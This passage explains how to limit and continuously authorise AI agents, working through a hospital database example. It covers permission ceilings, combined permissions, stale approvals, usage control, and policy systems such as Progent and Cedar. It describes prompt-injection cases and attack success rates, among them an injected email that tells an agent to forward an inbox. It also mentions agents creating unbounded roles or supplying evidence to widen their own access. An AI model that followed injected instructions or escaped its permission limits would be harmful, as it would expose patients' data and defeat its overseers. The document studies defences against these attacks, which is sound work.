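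Amazon's cloud division offers ceilings as "permission boundaries". AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends one for every role that an agent uses, because the limit holds even if somebody modifies the role's policies. It also recommends organisation-wide limits that apply to every agent account, and temporary credentials with a "session policy" that narrows them to one task. In the ordinary case, an action has to appear in all four sets:

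*allowed actions = role's policy ∩ permission boundary ∩ organisation-wide limits ∩ session policy*

Suppose the hospital moves its database to AWS. The role's policy lets the agent read logs, take backups and change performance settings, and the boundary lists the same three actions. An engineer then changes the policy to allow everything. If the agent tries to delete the database, AWS blocks the request because the boundary doesn't list deletion. The boundary grants no permissions by itself, so removing backups from the policy would still stop the agent from taking them.

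The formula leaves out policies attached to the resource, some of which can grant access that a boundary does not limit. In AWS, an explicit denial overrides any grant, so the hospital should explicitly deny any action the agent must never take.

A ceiling also fails if the agent can remove it, edit it or create a subject that does not have it. An agent with permission to create roles could make one with no boundary and use that instead. AWS lets administrators require every role the agent creates to carry the same boundary. For the hospital, it would be simpler to set a boundary that does not allow any account management, since database repair does not need it. The agent should also have no write access to the harness's settings or the files that hold its policy.

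Different people should administer the policy and the boundary. If the engineer in the example had been able to edit both, he or she might have raised both in the same late-night decision. The boundary's administrator should not be another agent that reads the first agent's messages, because the first agent could then influence its own limit.

Ceilings can also depend on circumstances. AWS suggests conditions based on the region, the time, the network a request comes from and the tags on a resource. The hospital could tag its test databases and let the agent delete only those. AWS notes that these conditions limit only where and when the stated permissions apply.

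Deciding the most an agent should be allowed to do is harder than enforcing that limit. AWS provides a tool that proposes a policy from records of the permissions a role has used, and advises reviewing permissions every quarter. These records are an imperfect guide because they include any mistaken actions and may omit a repair that the agent needs to make only once a year. AWS also warns against expanding an agent's access whenever it encounters an error without first checking whether the agent should have attempted the action.

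A boundary on the agent's role does nothing about credentials for other accounts, such as the token that the PocketOS agent found.

### Harmless permissions that combine

Staff usually approve permissions one at a time, but an agent can combine them. Reading appointments is part of the hospital agent's job, and searching the web for an error message seems harmless. With both permissions, the agent can send a patient's name outside the hospital by including the name in a search query.

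Microsoft's July 2026 guidance gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk, but the agent can link data across all four and take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Microsoft also describes how access accumulates. A team gives an agent a broad reading role because its first task only involves reading. The team then wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and adds a wider role than it meant to instead of redesigning the first one. The guidance gives no figures for how often this causes harm.

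Microsoft recommends separate roles or tools for gathering evidence and for making repairs. It also advises companies to limit every role by resource, data and operation, and to use software that analyses an agent's permissions together. Software is needed because there are so many combinations. An agent with 40 permissions has 780 pairs of them, not counting chains of three or more.

Attacks on real agents also suggest that checking single permissions is not enough. Christodorescu and colleagues classify 11 such attacks by the security principle that failed. In most of them, the system failed to control the flow of information, while a minority violated least privilege. The researchers chose the attacks as illustrations, so the proportions may not hold for attacks in general.

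Permissions can also combine across agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to find these combinations before deployment. Least privilege concerns what one identity can access, and "least autonomy" adds the access that arises when that identity's permissions combine with those of agents it can influence.

The method starts by arranging a company's resources in a tree, with divisions at the top, then departments, teams and single resources. The distance between two actions depends on where their branches meet:

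*d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)*

*D* is the depth of the lowest point in the tree that both resources share, and *F* is a multiplier from 1 to 2 that increases with the data's sensitivity. Two actions on the same resource have distance zero. In Parisel's example, two highly sensitive resources (*F* = 1.75) are about 0.014 apart within one team, 0.219 apart in different departments of one division, and 0.875 apart in different divisions.

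The next step is to draw an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The arrow stays only if the pair's permissions span at least a distance that the company has chosen. Each agent's "effective autonomy" is then everything it can do itself plus everything that agents along the arrows can do. A system passes if it meets three conditions:

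- No agent's effective autonomy spans more than a set budget.
- The company has authorised every arrow.
- No group of agents has a dangerous combination. One such combination is an agent that can approve another's access and also influence what the other does. Another is an agent that can influence whoever approves its own access. The company can also list areas that must stay separate, such as production and financial control, and the test then flags linked agents whose combined reach covers both.

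Parisel applied the method to ten invented agents, with a threshold of 0.219 for arrows and a budget of 0.5. Two agents exceeded the budget with their own permissions. Two pairs failed although each agent in them was within the budget. In one pair, the first agent wrote evidence into a review queue, and the second read the queue and made a decision that could release a document to the first. A review of either agent alone would have found only modest access.

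The hospital would have the same problem if its maintenance agent could request wider access by writing a ticket for a second agent to approve. A prompt injection that deceived the first agent could then reach the second through the ticket. The hospital could prevent this by having a person approve these requests instead.

Parisel built the example to contain each kind of failure, so it shows how the test works but not how common such pairs are in real companies or how many false alarms the test would raise. The distance measure ignores the type of operation, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is zero. The model also doesn't represent time or the order of actions. Software can enforce rules about order while agents work, but a check before deployment can remove one of the permissions before anyone depends on it.

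The calculation takes little computing power. Ten agents with 20 permissions each give at most 36,000 pairs of actions to compare. Most of the work is drawing up the tree, the sensitivity labels and the list of who approves what, and staff have to repeat the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval rules change.

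## Why is one approval not enough for an agent that keeps acting?

An approval is a decision by a person or an automated reviewer to allow an action. It often produces a grant, a recorded permission that lets the agent act later without asking again. The reviewer decides on the facts of the moment, but the agent may use the grant hours afterwards. In the meantime:

- the resource the agent works on can change;
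- the agent can take a different action from the one the reviewer had in mind;
- the agent's model, memory or circumstances can change;
- the task can end while the grant remains usable;
- small risks can add up over many actions.

Any of these can make a sensible approval harmful, and together they are the main argument for continuous constraint.

### The resource changes

The hospital's agent finds that a patient has two identical bookings, A and B, and decides to cancel B. Before it does, the patient notices the duplicate and cancels A on the hospital's website. The agent then cancels B, leaving the patient with no appointment. The agent had permission to cancel bookings throughout, so checking its permission again would not have revealed that A no longer existed.

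This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, in which a program checks a fact and then acts on it after the fact has changed. Such flaws are much older than agents. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, in which a program with elevated privilege checks that a user may open the file at a given path, then opens that path. If an attacker replaces the file with a link to another one between the two steps, the program opens a file it never checked. Programmers avoid this by using a direct reference to the file for both steps instead of looking up its path twice, or by combining the check and the use in a single operation.

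Agents widen the gap between a check and the action that relies on it, because the model has to process the result of one call before it produces the next. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls and judged that this gap could create a flaw in 56 of them. The figure does not measure how often agents failed.

Jiang and colleagues tested ten agents that operate a web browser. In one test, the user asks the agent to buy a ticket if it costs $600 or less. The page shows $500, but the price rises to $700 while the model is working. All ten agents failed when values changed in this way. Three did cope with layout changes, because they select a button by its identity in the page's code rather than its position on the screen.

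A warning in the prompt made no measurable difference. The researchers then gave one agent software that monitored the page while the model worked and cancelled the action if anything relevant had changed. This prevented the flaw in all 14 test cases and cut the gap from roughly ten seconds to about 0.13 seconds. Lilienthal and Hong merged pairs of tool calls into one, which cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds in a simulated Slack workspace. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, includes only these two papers on the flaw.

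The hospital's database can close the gap completely. The agent's cancellation tool could lock both bookings, check that both are still active and cancel B, all in one transaction. The website needs the same check, or the patient could cancel A a moment after the agent cancels B.

### The action differs from the approved one

Staff approve a request to "remove the duplicates from tonight's import", expecting about forty deletions. The agent treats any two bookings with the same surname and date as duplicates, and deletes 900. Staff approved a description of the task, which fits both the deletions they expected and the ones the agent made.

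Two plans for the same goal can also need very different access, as Wei and Xiong point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026). The hospital's agent could look for duplicates inside the database or upload the records to an outside matching service.

Wei and Xiong also describe how a restriction can get lost between systems. Suppose a user approves sending one summary to Alice. The agent's credential records only that it may send email, and the mail server checks only that the credential is valid. The agent could therefore send a different file to somebody else and still pass every check.

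European payment rules prevent this for bank customers, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill explain in *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026). The code that approves a remote payment works only for the amount and payee the customer saw, and changing either voids it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar gate for agents, which checks just before an action takes effect that all its parts were authorised together as one exact action. If the hospital's staff approved a list of forty booking numbers, the harness would refuse to delete any other booking.

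### The agent or its circumstances change

On Monday, staff approve an agent for overnight database repairs after watching it work for a week. On Thursday, the supplier replaces the agent's model with a newer one. The agent keeps the same account and permissions, but the staff have never seen the new model work on their database.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats the model and its harness as a single subject, so a new instruction, memory or tool also changes the agent the user approved. It lists six overlapping kinds of change that can make an approval out of date.

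| Kind of change | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Control state | The supplier replaces the model, or staff rewrite the agent's standing instructions |
| Capability | An engineer gives the agent a web-search tool |
| Delegation | The agent creates a helper to read the logs |
| Task phase | The agent finishes testing a repair on a copy and moves to the live database |
| Trust context | Text from a booking form ends up in the agent's long-term memory |
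| Enforcement | Somebody switches off the sandbox or the logging |

A change of task phase is easy to miss because the agent stays the same. If the hospital compared only the agent's list of tools, it would find no difference between a trial run and a live repair.

The right response also depends on what changed. Some changes reduce the access a task needs, as when a program on the hospital's own server replaces an online service. Others, such as adding a helper, may call for giving the helper a narrower grant than the agent's and leaving the agent's grant unchanged.

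### The task ends but the grant remains

At 9 p.m., staff let the agent read the billing table to check whether a double booking led to a double charge. The job takes ten minutes, but nobody withdraws the access. At 3 a.m., the agent reads a log entry containing a prompt-injected request for billing data, and it still has the access needed to comply. The PocketOS token likewise still worked when an agent found it during an unrelated job.

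In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built a monitor that withdraws a coding agent's temporary access when the agent completes the part of the task that needed it. In one example, an agent editing one file gets access to a second file and loses that access once the tests pass. The agent cannot keep this access by explaining why it still needs the file.

Santos-Grueiro compared this monitor with one that issued the same grants at the same points but could not withdraw them. When agents tried to reuse a grant after its purpose had ended, the first monitor refused all ten attempts and the second allowed all ten, as expected from their designs. The task success rate, which is more informative, was the same with both monitors, so in this small test withdrawing grants did not stop agents from finishing their work.

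Developers let approvals persist so that users don't have to answer the same question repeatedly, and because a scheduled agent may run when nobody is there to answer. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly these approvals build up. After 64 ordinary tasks, the share of actions that would have needed approval from a fresh start but no longer did was about 11% for the coding agent OpenCode, 12% for Codex and 84% for Gemini CLI. For a fourth coding agent, Goose, the share reached 100% after a single task because Goose stored each approval for a whole tool.

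The researchers then ran 508 AgentDojo attack cases on six families of models, with and without grants retained from 64 earlier tasks. Without the grants, no attack succeeded, because the harness stopped to ask for approval. With them, the attack success rate rose by up to 35.1 percentage points. The rate stayed near zero for two families, because Llama-3.3-70B rarely attempted the attacker's action and Claude Sonnet 5 attempted it in only one case.

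The grants did not make the models more willing to follow the attacker. GPT-4.1 attempted the harmful action in 37% of cases without grants and 41% with them, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's rate fell from 90% to 48%. The difference was that the harness no longer asked. The effect also shrank as the harness reused approvals more narrowly:

| When an earlier approval still counted | Attack success in the four affected families |
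|---|---|
| Any use of the same tool | 11.4% to 35.1% |
| The same tool within a limited scope | 1.6% to 11.6% |
| The same tool on exactly the same resource | 1.2% to 3.9% |
| Only during the task for which the user gave it | 0% |

Matching the exact resource did not bring the rate to zero, because a later malicious task can involve the same resource as an earlier legitimate one.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 55 live cases on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, five times in each condition. In these cases, the agent's surroundings had changed so that an already approved action would now do something different. Retained approvals raised attack success by 24.9 points on average. The increase was smallest for Codex, which matched approvals most narrowly of the three.

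Both experiments probably overstate the benefit of asking again, because they count an attack as stopped whenever the harness has to ask, even though a real user might say yes. They also test only attacks, so they don't show how often retained grants cause harm in ordinary work.

### Small risks add up

An agent that keeps acting keeps taking risks, even if nothing else changes. If each action has the same independent probability *p* of causing harm, the probability of at least one harmful action among *n* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the incident surveys.

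Suppose the hospital agent's risk of a harmful action is 0.1% per action. Over 1,000 actions, the probability of at least one harmful action is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A check that stops nine in ten harmful actions lowers the risk per action to 0.01% and the probability over 1,000 actions to about 9.5%, but after 10,000 actions with the check in place, the probability is again about 63%.

The formula assumes that the outcome of each action is independent of the others, which is often false for agents. Suppose that on one night in a hundred the agent misreads the format of the log, and on that night each action has a 10% chance of causing harm. On other nights there is no risk. The average risk is still 0.1% per action, but only about 1% of nights include any harm, instead of 63%. Each bad night has around 100 harmful actions, so the average number of harmful actions per night is one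 in both cases.

The check's failures can cluster too. Suppose nine in ten of the agent's errors are wrongful deletions, which the check always stops, and the rest are wrong dates, which it never stops. It stops 90% of errors overall, but none on a night when the agent's only errors are wrong dates. The hospital should therefore have another rule that pauses the agent after several unusual changes of any type.

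Actions that are each harmless can also add up to harm. If an agent may postpone an appointment by up to one day at a time, fourteen permitted changes can delay a biopsy by two weeks. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that approving actions one at a time cannot detect this. Wei and Xiong give a similar example with several agents: if two agents may each make one purchase for the same task, they will buy two items. In their review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues name how to limit accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

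### Usage control

Computer scientists modeled repeated checks long before language-model agents existed. In the access matrix, a right stays in its cell, used or not, and permits repeated access until someone removes it. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), observe that systems usually check access before granting it and then let it continue without further checks. Under their model, usage control, a system decides whether a right exists when a subject tries to use it, and can revisit that decision during use.

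A decision in this model can depend on three things. The hospital could use all of them:

- Authorisations are rules about the attributes of the subject and the object. The agent may change a booking only if it has some of its hourly allowance left.
- Obligations are things that somebody has to do before or during the use. The agent has to make a backup before a repair, and keep the log running throughout. The duty can also fall on someone else, such as a member of staff who has to be on call.
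- Conditions are facts about the surroundings. The agent may rebuild an index only while the clinics are closed.

Park and Sandhu write the basic rules for authorisations as follows:

*allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)*

*stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)*

Here *s* is the subject, *o* the object, *r* the right, and *ATT* their attributes. In the first rule, the system allows a use only if the advance check *preA* succeeds, though it can add other requirements. In the second rule, the system stops a use already under way if the ongoing check *onA* fails. Park and Sandhu give the example of continually checking whether someone has revoked a user's access, and note that systems rarely did this.

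The model's other main feature is that using a right can change the attributes that the next decision depends on. In Park and Sandhu's example, a reader buys electronic books with prepaid credit. The system allows a purchase if the credit covers the price, then subtracts the price from the credit. A hospital can similarly limit the agent to twenty changes an hour by subtracting one from a counter at each change and refusing further changes at zero. A fixed approval cannot enforce this limit, because the twenty-first request looks the same as the first.

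Most of an agent's tool calls are short, so it is usually enough to check each one beforehand and update the counters. Ongoing checks matter for longer operations, such as a repair script that runs for forty minutes and may still be running when the clinics open.

Wei and Xiong call usage control the closest ancestor of their model, but say that it didn't account for subjects that choose their own operations, or for effects in other organisations' systems. Several agents can also share one allowance. If two agents both find that one change remains and both make it, they exceed the limit, which is another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. Wei and Xiong solve this by reserving part of the allowance in the same indivisible step that checks it. If a call times out, the agent may not know whether the change took place, and trying again could make it twice.

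### Grants that depend on the agent's state or on evidence

Usage control does not specify which attributes matter. Two proposals from 2026 focus on the agent's state and on evidence that the agent is reliable.

In Zhang and Zhang's state-bound authorisation, a grant fixes three things from the start. One is a ceiling *B*. Another is the access that is active at first, which has to lie within *B*. The last is a "transition envelope", a list of the kinds of change that the grant can survive. If any other kind of change has occurred, a monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is within the ceiling. Otherwise the agent's access at time *t* is whatever the system proposes, cut down to fit the ceiling:

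*Pₜ = P_proposed ∩ B*

Access can shrink at any time, but can grow only with the kind of evidence the grant specifies. No evidence can raise *B*, which only the user can replace. Zhang and Zhang insist on this because the agent often produces the evidence itself, for example by running its own tests, and could otherwise help justify expanding its own access.

The hospital's envelope might let the agent save new notes about log formats but not change models. Zhang and Zhang point out that a simpler rule, which would cancel the grant whenever any part of the agent changed, would reject many harmless changes.

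The paper proves that every protected effect stays within a ceiling that some user issued, under four main assumptions: the monitor checks every protected action, it never underestimates an action's effects, helpers get no more access than their parents may pass on, and the agent cannot alter the monitor. The paper does not yet measure how often harmless changes would interrupt work.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, ties access to evidence instead. A piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if it is both valid and applicable to the current situation *Xₜ*:

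*χₑ(t) = Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)*

Suppose the hospital tested its agent on thousands of bookings and found it reliable, then merged with a clinic that writes the day before the month. The hospital's own records put the month first, so the test results, though still valid, are little evidence of how the agent will handle the clinic's records. Under Shajari's scheme, the agent might lose its write permission for those records and only suggest repairs until staff had tested it on them. Shajari's own example is a trading agent that loses some of its freedom when a market crisis goes beyond the conditions of its tests.

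The scheme also handles actions waiting in a queue by numbering each version of the agent's access. If the agent gets permission for an order under version 41, and its trading limit falls before the order goes out, the current version becomes 42 and the system rejects the order. The security organisation OWASP illustrates the danger with a purchasing agent that gets authorisation for a purchase, then completes it on that authorisation even though the user's spending limit has since fallen.

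Shajari tested a prototype with a simulated broker. The prototype cut access when evidence stopped applying, restored it later and rejected out-of-date orders. These tests show that the software follows its rules in one setting, but not that the rules would prevent harm in a hospital or a real market. Both proposals also depend on the monitor receiving notice of the change. If nobody reports the merger to the monitor, the agent keeps its old access.

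### What repeated checks cost

The argument against checking every action is that it takes time, blocks legitimate work and tires the people who have to answer the approval requests. The strength of this argument depends on who or what does the checking.

Software can check each action with little delay. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model typically needed 5 to 15 seconds to produce an action. At that rate, checking the hospital's 3,000 calls in a night would add at most two and a half minutes. A person who spent ten seconds on each call would need more than eight hours, and would probably stop reading the requests carefully well before the end. Repeated checks are therefore practical only if software makes most of them.

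Blocked work is a more serious drawback, because wrongful refusals add up as risks do. If a check wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate calls, and these errors are independent, a repair that needs 50 calls has about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing without a refusal. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their check can stop an agent because of a harmless change, such as a new advertisement on the page. Zhang and colleagues found that limiting each approval to one task removed the extra attacks, but users then have to approve the same legitimate action again in the next task.

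The hospital can reduce this burden by handling refusals according to their cause. If a booking has changed since the agent read it, the agent can read it again and decide again, which takes seconds and needs no staff. If the agent asks for something outside its limits, the request can wait until morning unless the delay would endanger a patient.

### When one approval is enough

One approval is enough for some actions. Suppose a staff member approves moving booking 4127 from 10:00 on Tuesday to 10:00 on Wednesday, if it is still on Tuesday and the new slot is still free. The database checks both conditions in the same step as the move, so neither can become outdated. The agent makes the move within seconds, and the approval then expires. The agent can't use the approval for another booking or use it again later. If the decision was wrong, staff can move the appointment back.

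The approval would be much less adequate if the harness held it until the next day or let the agent use it for other bookings. Moving the appointment back also no longer undoes the harm once the patient has read a message about the new time and cancelled a day's work. For an irreversible action, such as sending a patient's records to another hospital, an exact approval ensures that the agent sends the right file to the right address, but it can't correct a mistaken decision to send it.

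A person can also approve a rule once and have software apply it to every call, perhaps thousands of them. For example, staff might let the agent reschedule up to twenty appointments an hour, but none in oncology and none by more than a day in total. This works only if staff can state the rule precisely enough for software to apply it.

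## How can a limit be written so that a machine can enforce it?

Suppose the hospital tells its agent to "keep the database healthy, do nothing risky". No program can check a tool call against that instruction, because it doesn't define "healthy" or "risky" in terms a program can test. Staff first have to restate the instruction as facts that software can look up when a call arrives. For each permitted action, they need to specify the operation, the object, the values the call may contain, who may act, for what purpose, when and how many times, and what happens after a refusal.

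### A policy for the hospital agent

Three rules might cover much of the agent's riskier work. The harness refuses any call that no rule allows.

| | Duplicates rule | Index rule | Connections rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Night repair agent | Night repair agent | Night repair agent |
| Operation | Cancel | Execute | Reconfigure |
| Object | Bookings outside oncology | The script that rebuilds an index | The server's connection limit |
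| Conditions on the arguments | Another active booking has the same patient, clinic, date and time | The table is "appointments" | The new value is between 100 and 300 |
| Purpose | A ticket for duplicate bookings is open | A ticket for a damaged index is open | A ticket for a slow server is open |
| Time | 18:00 to 08:00 | 22:00 to 05:00 | Any time |
| Maximum | 20 an hour | One a night | Two a night |
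| After a refusal | Leave the booking for the morning staff | Tell the agent why, so that it can try again later | Phone the engineer on call |

Purpose is the hardest of these to check. Software can't determine the reason behind a model's request, and the model's own explanation is poor evidence because a prompt injection can change it. This policy instead uses tickets opened by the hospital's monitoring software. The agent can't open tickets, so it can't invent a reason to act.

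Suppose tickets for duplicate bookings and a slow server are open, and the agent makes four requests:

| Time | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 23:10 | Cancel dermatology booking 5512, an exact copy of 5511; eight cancellations so far this hour | Passes the duplicates rule |
| 23:40 | Cancel oncology booking 6020, also an exact copy | Refused, because the rule excludes oncology |
| 02:00 | Raise the connection limit from 200 to 250; no earlier change tonight | Passes the connections rule |
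| 02:05 | Create a database account named "support" | Refused, because no rule covers accounts |

The harness blocks the last request by default, without anyone having to foresee it, but it would also block an unforeseen useful repair. The oncology refusal has a drawback too. Until staff cancel the duplicate in the morning, it occupies a slot that another patient could have taken.

Staff could write these rules in a general policy language such as Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon. The duplicates rule might look like this:

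```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"night-repair",
  action == Action::"cancel",
  resource is Booking
)
when {
  resource.clinic != "oncology" &&
  context.hasActiveDuplicate &&
  context.duplicatesTicketOpen &&
  context.isNightShift &&
  context.cancelledThisHour < 20
};
```

Cedar refuses a request unless a "permit" rule matches it, and a matching "forbid" rule overrides every permit. It doesn't store information about earlier requests, so the harness has to count the cancellations and supply the total in the "context". The harness also has to look for the duplicate and the ticket, and to decide what happens after a refusal. If the harness supplies incorrect facts, Cedar can make the wrong decision. For example, if the harness fails to increase the count, Cedar will permit any number of cancellations.

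### Progent

The hospital agent does the same job every night, so its staff can write a policy once. A personal assistant might summarise emails in the morning and book a flight in the afternoon. Shi and colleagues argue that existing policy languages, including Cedar, do not suit such changing work. In their system, Progent, a language model writes a policy for each task and revises it as the agent learns more. Ordinary code applies the policy to every tool call.

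A Progent rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and can set conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is on a list, or match text against a pattern. A call *c* passes under the following condition:

*allowed(c) ⇔ (no forbid rule matches c) ∧ (at least one allow rule matches c)*

When Progent blocks a call, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. Shi and colleagues normally used the error message, which gives the reason for the block and reminds the agent of its original task so it can look for another way to finish it.

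The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. Later revisions are riskier because they depend on what the agent has found. Progent therefore splits each revision into two steps. The model first decides whether a call could make an update necessary, without seeing the call's result. It sees the result and proposes a new policy only if the answer is yes.

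A solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can all hold at once, then compares the two policies. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, the new policy *P′* is a narrowing when:

*A(P′) ⊆ A(P)*

In effect, the solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If no such call exists, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update is an expansion and needs approval. A single new permission makes an update an expansion, even if it removes many existing ones. For example, suppose the hospital agent may cancel bookings in twelve clinics, including dermatology but not oncology. A policy that covers only dermatology is a narrowing, but one that covers only dermatology and oncology is an expansion.

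Progent can therefore guarantee that the set of allowed calls never grows without approval, even if an attacker deceives the model that writes the policies. Approval can come from a person or from a fixed setting, such as one that accepts every expansion.

The example of Alice's email from the first section shows the whole process. The user asks the agent to do the tasks in her email, which has the subject "TODOs for the week".

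| Stage | What happens | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first call | The model reads the user's request | *P₁* allows only a search for emails from Alice's address with that subject |
| After call 1 | The agent finds Alice's list, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | *P₂* also allows reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval |
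| After call 2 | The agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice" | *P₃* allows Slack messages only to "alice". This is a narrowing, so it is automatic |
| After call 3 | The agent reads the emails, one of which tells it to forward the inbox to an attacker | *P₄* is the same as *P₃* |
| Call 4 | The agent tries to email the inbox to the attacker | No rule in *P₄* allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call |
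| Call 5 | The agent posts the summary to Slack | *P₅* is the same as *P₄* and allows the call |

After call 3, the injected email might have deceived the policy-writing model as well as the agent. The model would then have proposed a rule for sending email, and the solver would have classified that rule as an expansion. The attack would still have failed unless someone approved the change.

### How well Progent works

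Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another prompt-injection test, Progent cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The ASB test covered ten kinds of agent and five attack templates. They report that agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with Progent as without it. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped these attacks too.

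In these main tests Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore owes nothing to the guarantee about expansions, which has no force when every request succeeds. It depends on the model writing sensible policies and on code applying them. The researchers also compared other ways to handle expansions on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success | Effect on the agent's work |
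|---|---|---|
| Keep the first policy throughout | 2.5% | Cannot adapt to what the agent learns |
| Narrow automatically, refuse every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% | Blocks steps that the first policy did not foresee |
| Narrow automatically, approve every expansion | 1.0% | Completes more tasks than with a fixed policy |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% | Takes a person's time |

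Approving every expansion was safer than never updating the policy, probably because updates also remove permissions, as when *P₃* limited Slack messages to one person. The 0% in the last row depends on a careful reviewer who never allows payments to arbitrary recipients and rejects any malicious address.

Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, but the number of approval requests also depends on how often the policy changes. If one in ten of the hospital agent's 3,000 nightly calls led to an update, 6% would mean 18 requests a night, enough to keep the person approving them awake.

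Other researchers have confirmed much of the security result. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) ran Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written specifically against it succeeded 2.6% of the time. They tried only one template for that attack and did not test attacks that a computer optimises against the defence.

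Attacks that unfold over many steps succeeded more often. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a test in which the attacker spreads the malicious goal across several messages and files, so that no single one looks hostile. With Progent, 8.7% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini and 15.1% against the larger Qwen3-235B. Without a defence, about 70% succeeded against each model.

Ma and colleagues' results on task completion conflict with Progent's. They used *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of open-ended tasks in which the agent often has to work out its next step from what it reads. GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of these tasks with no defence and no attack, but only 6.7% with Progent. Ma and colleagues had an interest in the outcome, because they were comparing Progent with their own defence, with which the model completed 36.7%. But the gap is too large to ignore, and they plausibly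 explain it by saying that a policy based on the user's first request cannot account for steps the agent discovers later. A hospital agent that learns what to do from error logs is more like an agent doing these tasks than an assistant with a clear request.

Surapani and colleagues recommend judging such systems on wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users, as well as on attacks stopped. In Progent's results, wrongful refusals range from barely affecting the agent to making it nearly useless.

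### Sources of rules

A policy can come from administrators, logs of past use, a model given the task, or what users have agreed to before, and each source tends to produce its own kind of mistake.

| Source | Main advantage | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | They know the organisation's rules and which data are sensitive | They leave out unusual but legitimate work, or allow too much to avoid complaints |
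| Usage logs | They record what the agent has needed in practice | They treat past habits, including errors, as requirements |
| A model reading the task | It can write a new policy in seconds for each request | It misreads vague requests |
| Users' past consent | It reflects a real person's decision | It covers situations that the person did not have in mind |

Rules can be very effective when the administrators who write them know the work in advance. For *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system that also checks each tool call, researchers wrote a policy for each AgentDojo application from the descriptions of its tools and tasks, and froze the policies before testing so that they couldn't adjust them to the attacks. Hospital staff can't read descriptions of next year's faults in advance.

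The AWS tool described earlier drafts policies from logs, which partly solves that problem. But a 90-day log has only about a one-in-four chance of including a repair the agent makes once a year. The hospital could use the log to find permissions the agent hasn't used, and ask an engineer about each before removing it.

When a model writes the rules, the choice of model affects how well they block attacks. Ma and colleagues' defence starts with a default rule for each sensitive argument, such as the recipient of a payment. A model then reads the user's request and may loosen or tighten the defaults. Across 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two rules and Gemini-3-Flash loosened 67. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with Opus's rules and 5.8% with Gemini's.

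The researchers then let the models tighten the defaults but never loosen them, which is a ceiling like those described earlier. Attack success fell to zero with every model. But the ceiling didn't make the models better at writing useful rules. With the cheaper models' rules, the agent completed only 15% to 18% of tasks, down from 20% to 23% before the restriction.

Past consent is the least precise source of limits when the harness stores it for a whole tool, as Goose did. In an example from *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a user who chooses "Always Allow" for file search in a sales folder also lets the agent search the home folder later. If one tool can both list and delete files, consent to listing also covers deletion.

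An organisation can combine these sources. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a ceiling on permissions for each job role, a program that picks permissions for the current task, and a list of combinations of permissions that no agent may hold. Progent also accepts fixed rules from several parties in order of priority. At the hospital, the privacy officer's ban on reading billing data would come first, and no rule that an engineer or a model wrote later could override it.

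### Calculating the smallest permission

Software can calculate which permissions an agent needs from its planned tool calls, instead of relying on a model's guess. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this for services that use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on somebody's account without receiving the password. OAuth permissions are grouped into scopes, each of which allows a set of operations. For example, one Google Calendar scope may allow only reading events, while another also allows changing them.

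MiniScope first reads a service's documentation to find out which operations each scope allows. If one scope allows everything another does and more, MiniScope treats it as broader. Scope names can mislead. In Outlook, "Mail.Read" is not a narrower version of "Mail.ReadWrite", although the names suggest it is.

The agent then submits its plan, and a solver chooses the scopes with the lowest total cost:

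*minimise Σ cost(s) · xₛ, so that every planned call has at least one chosen scope that allows it*

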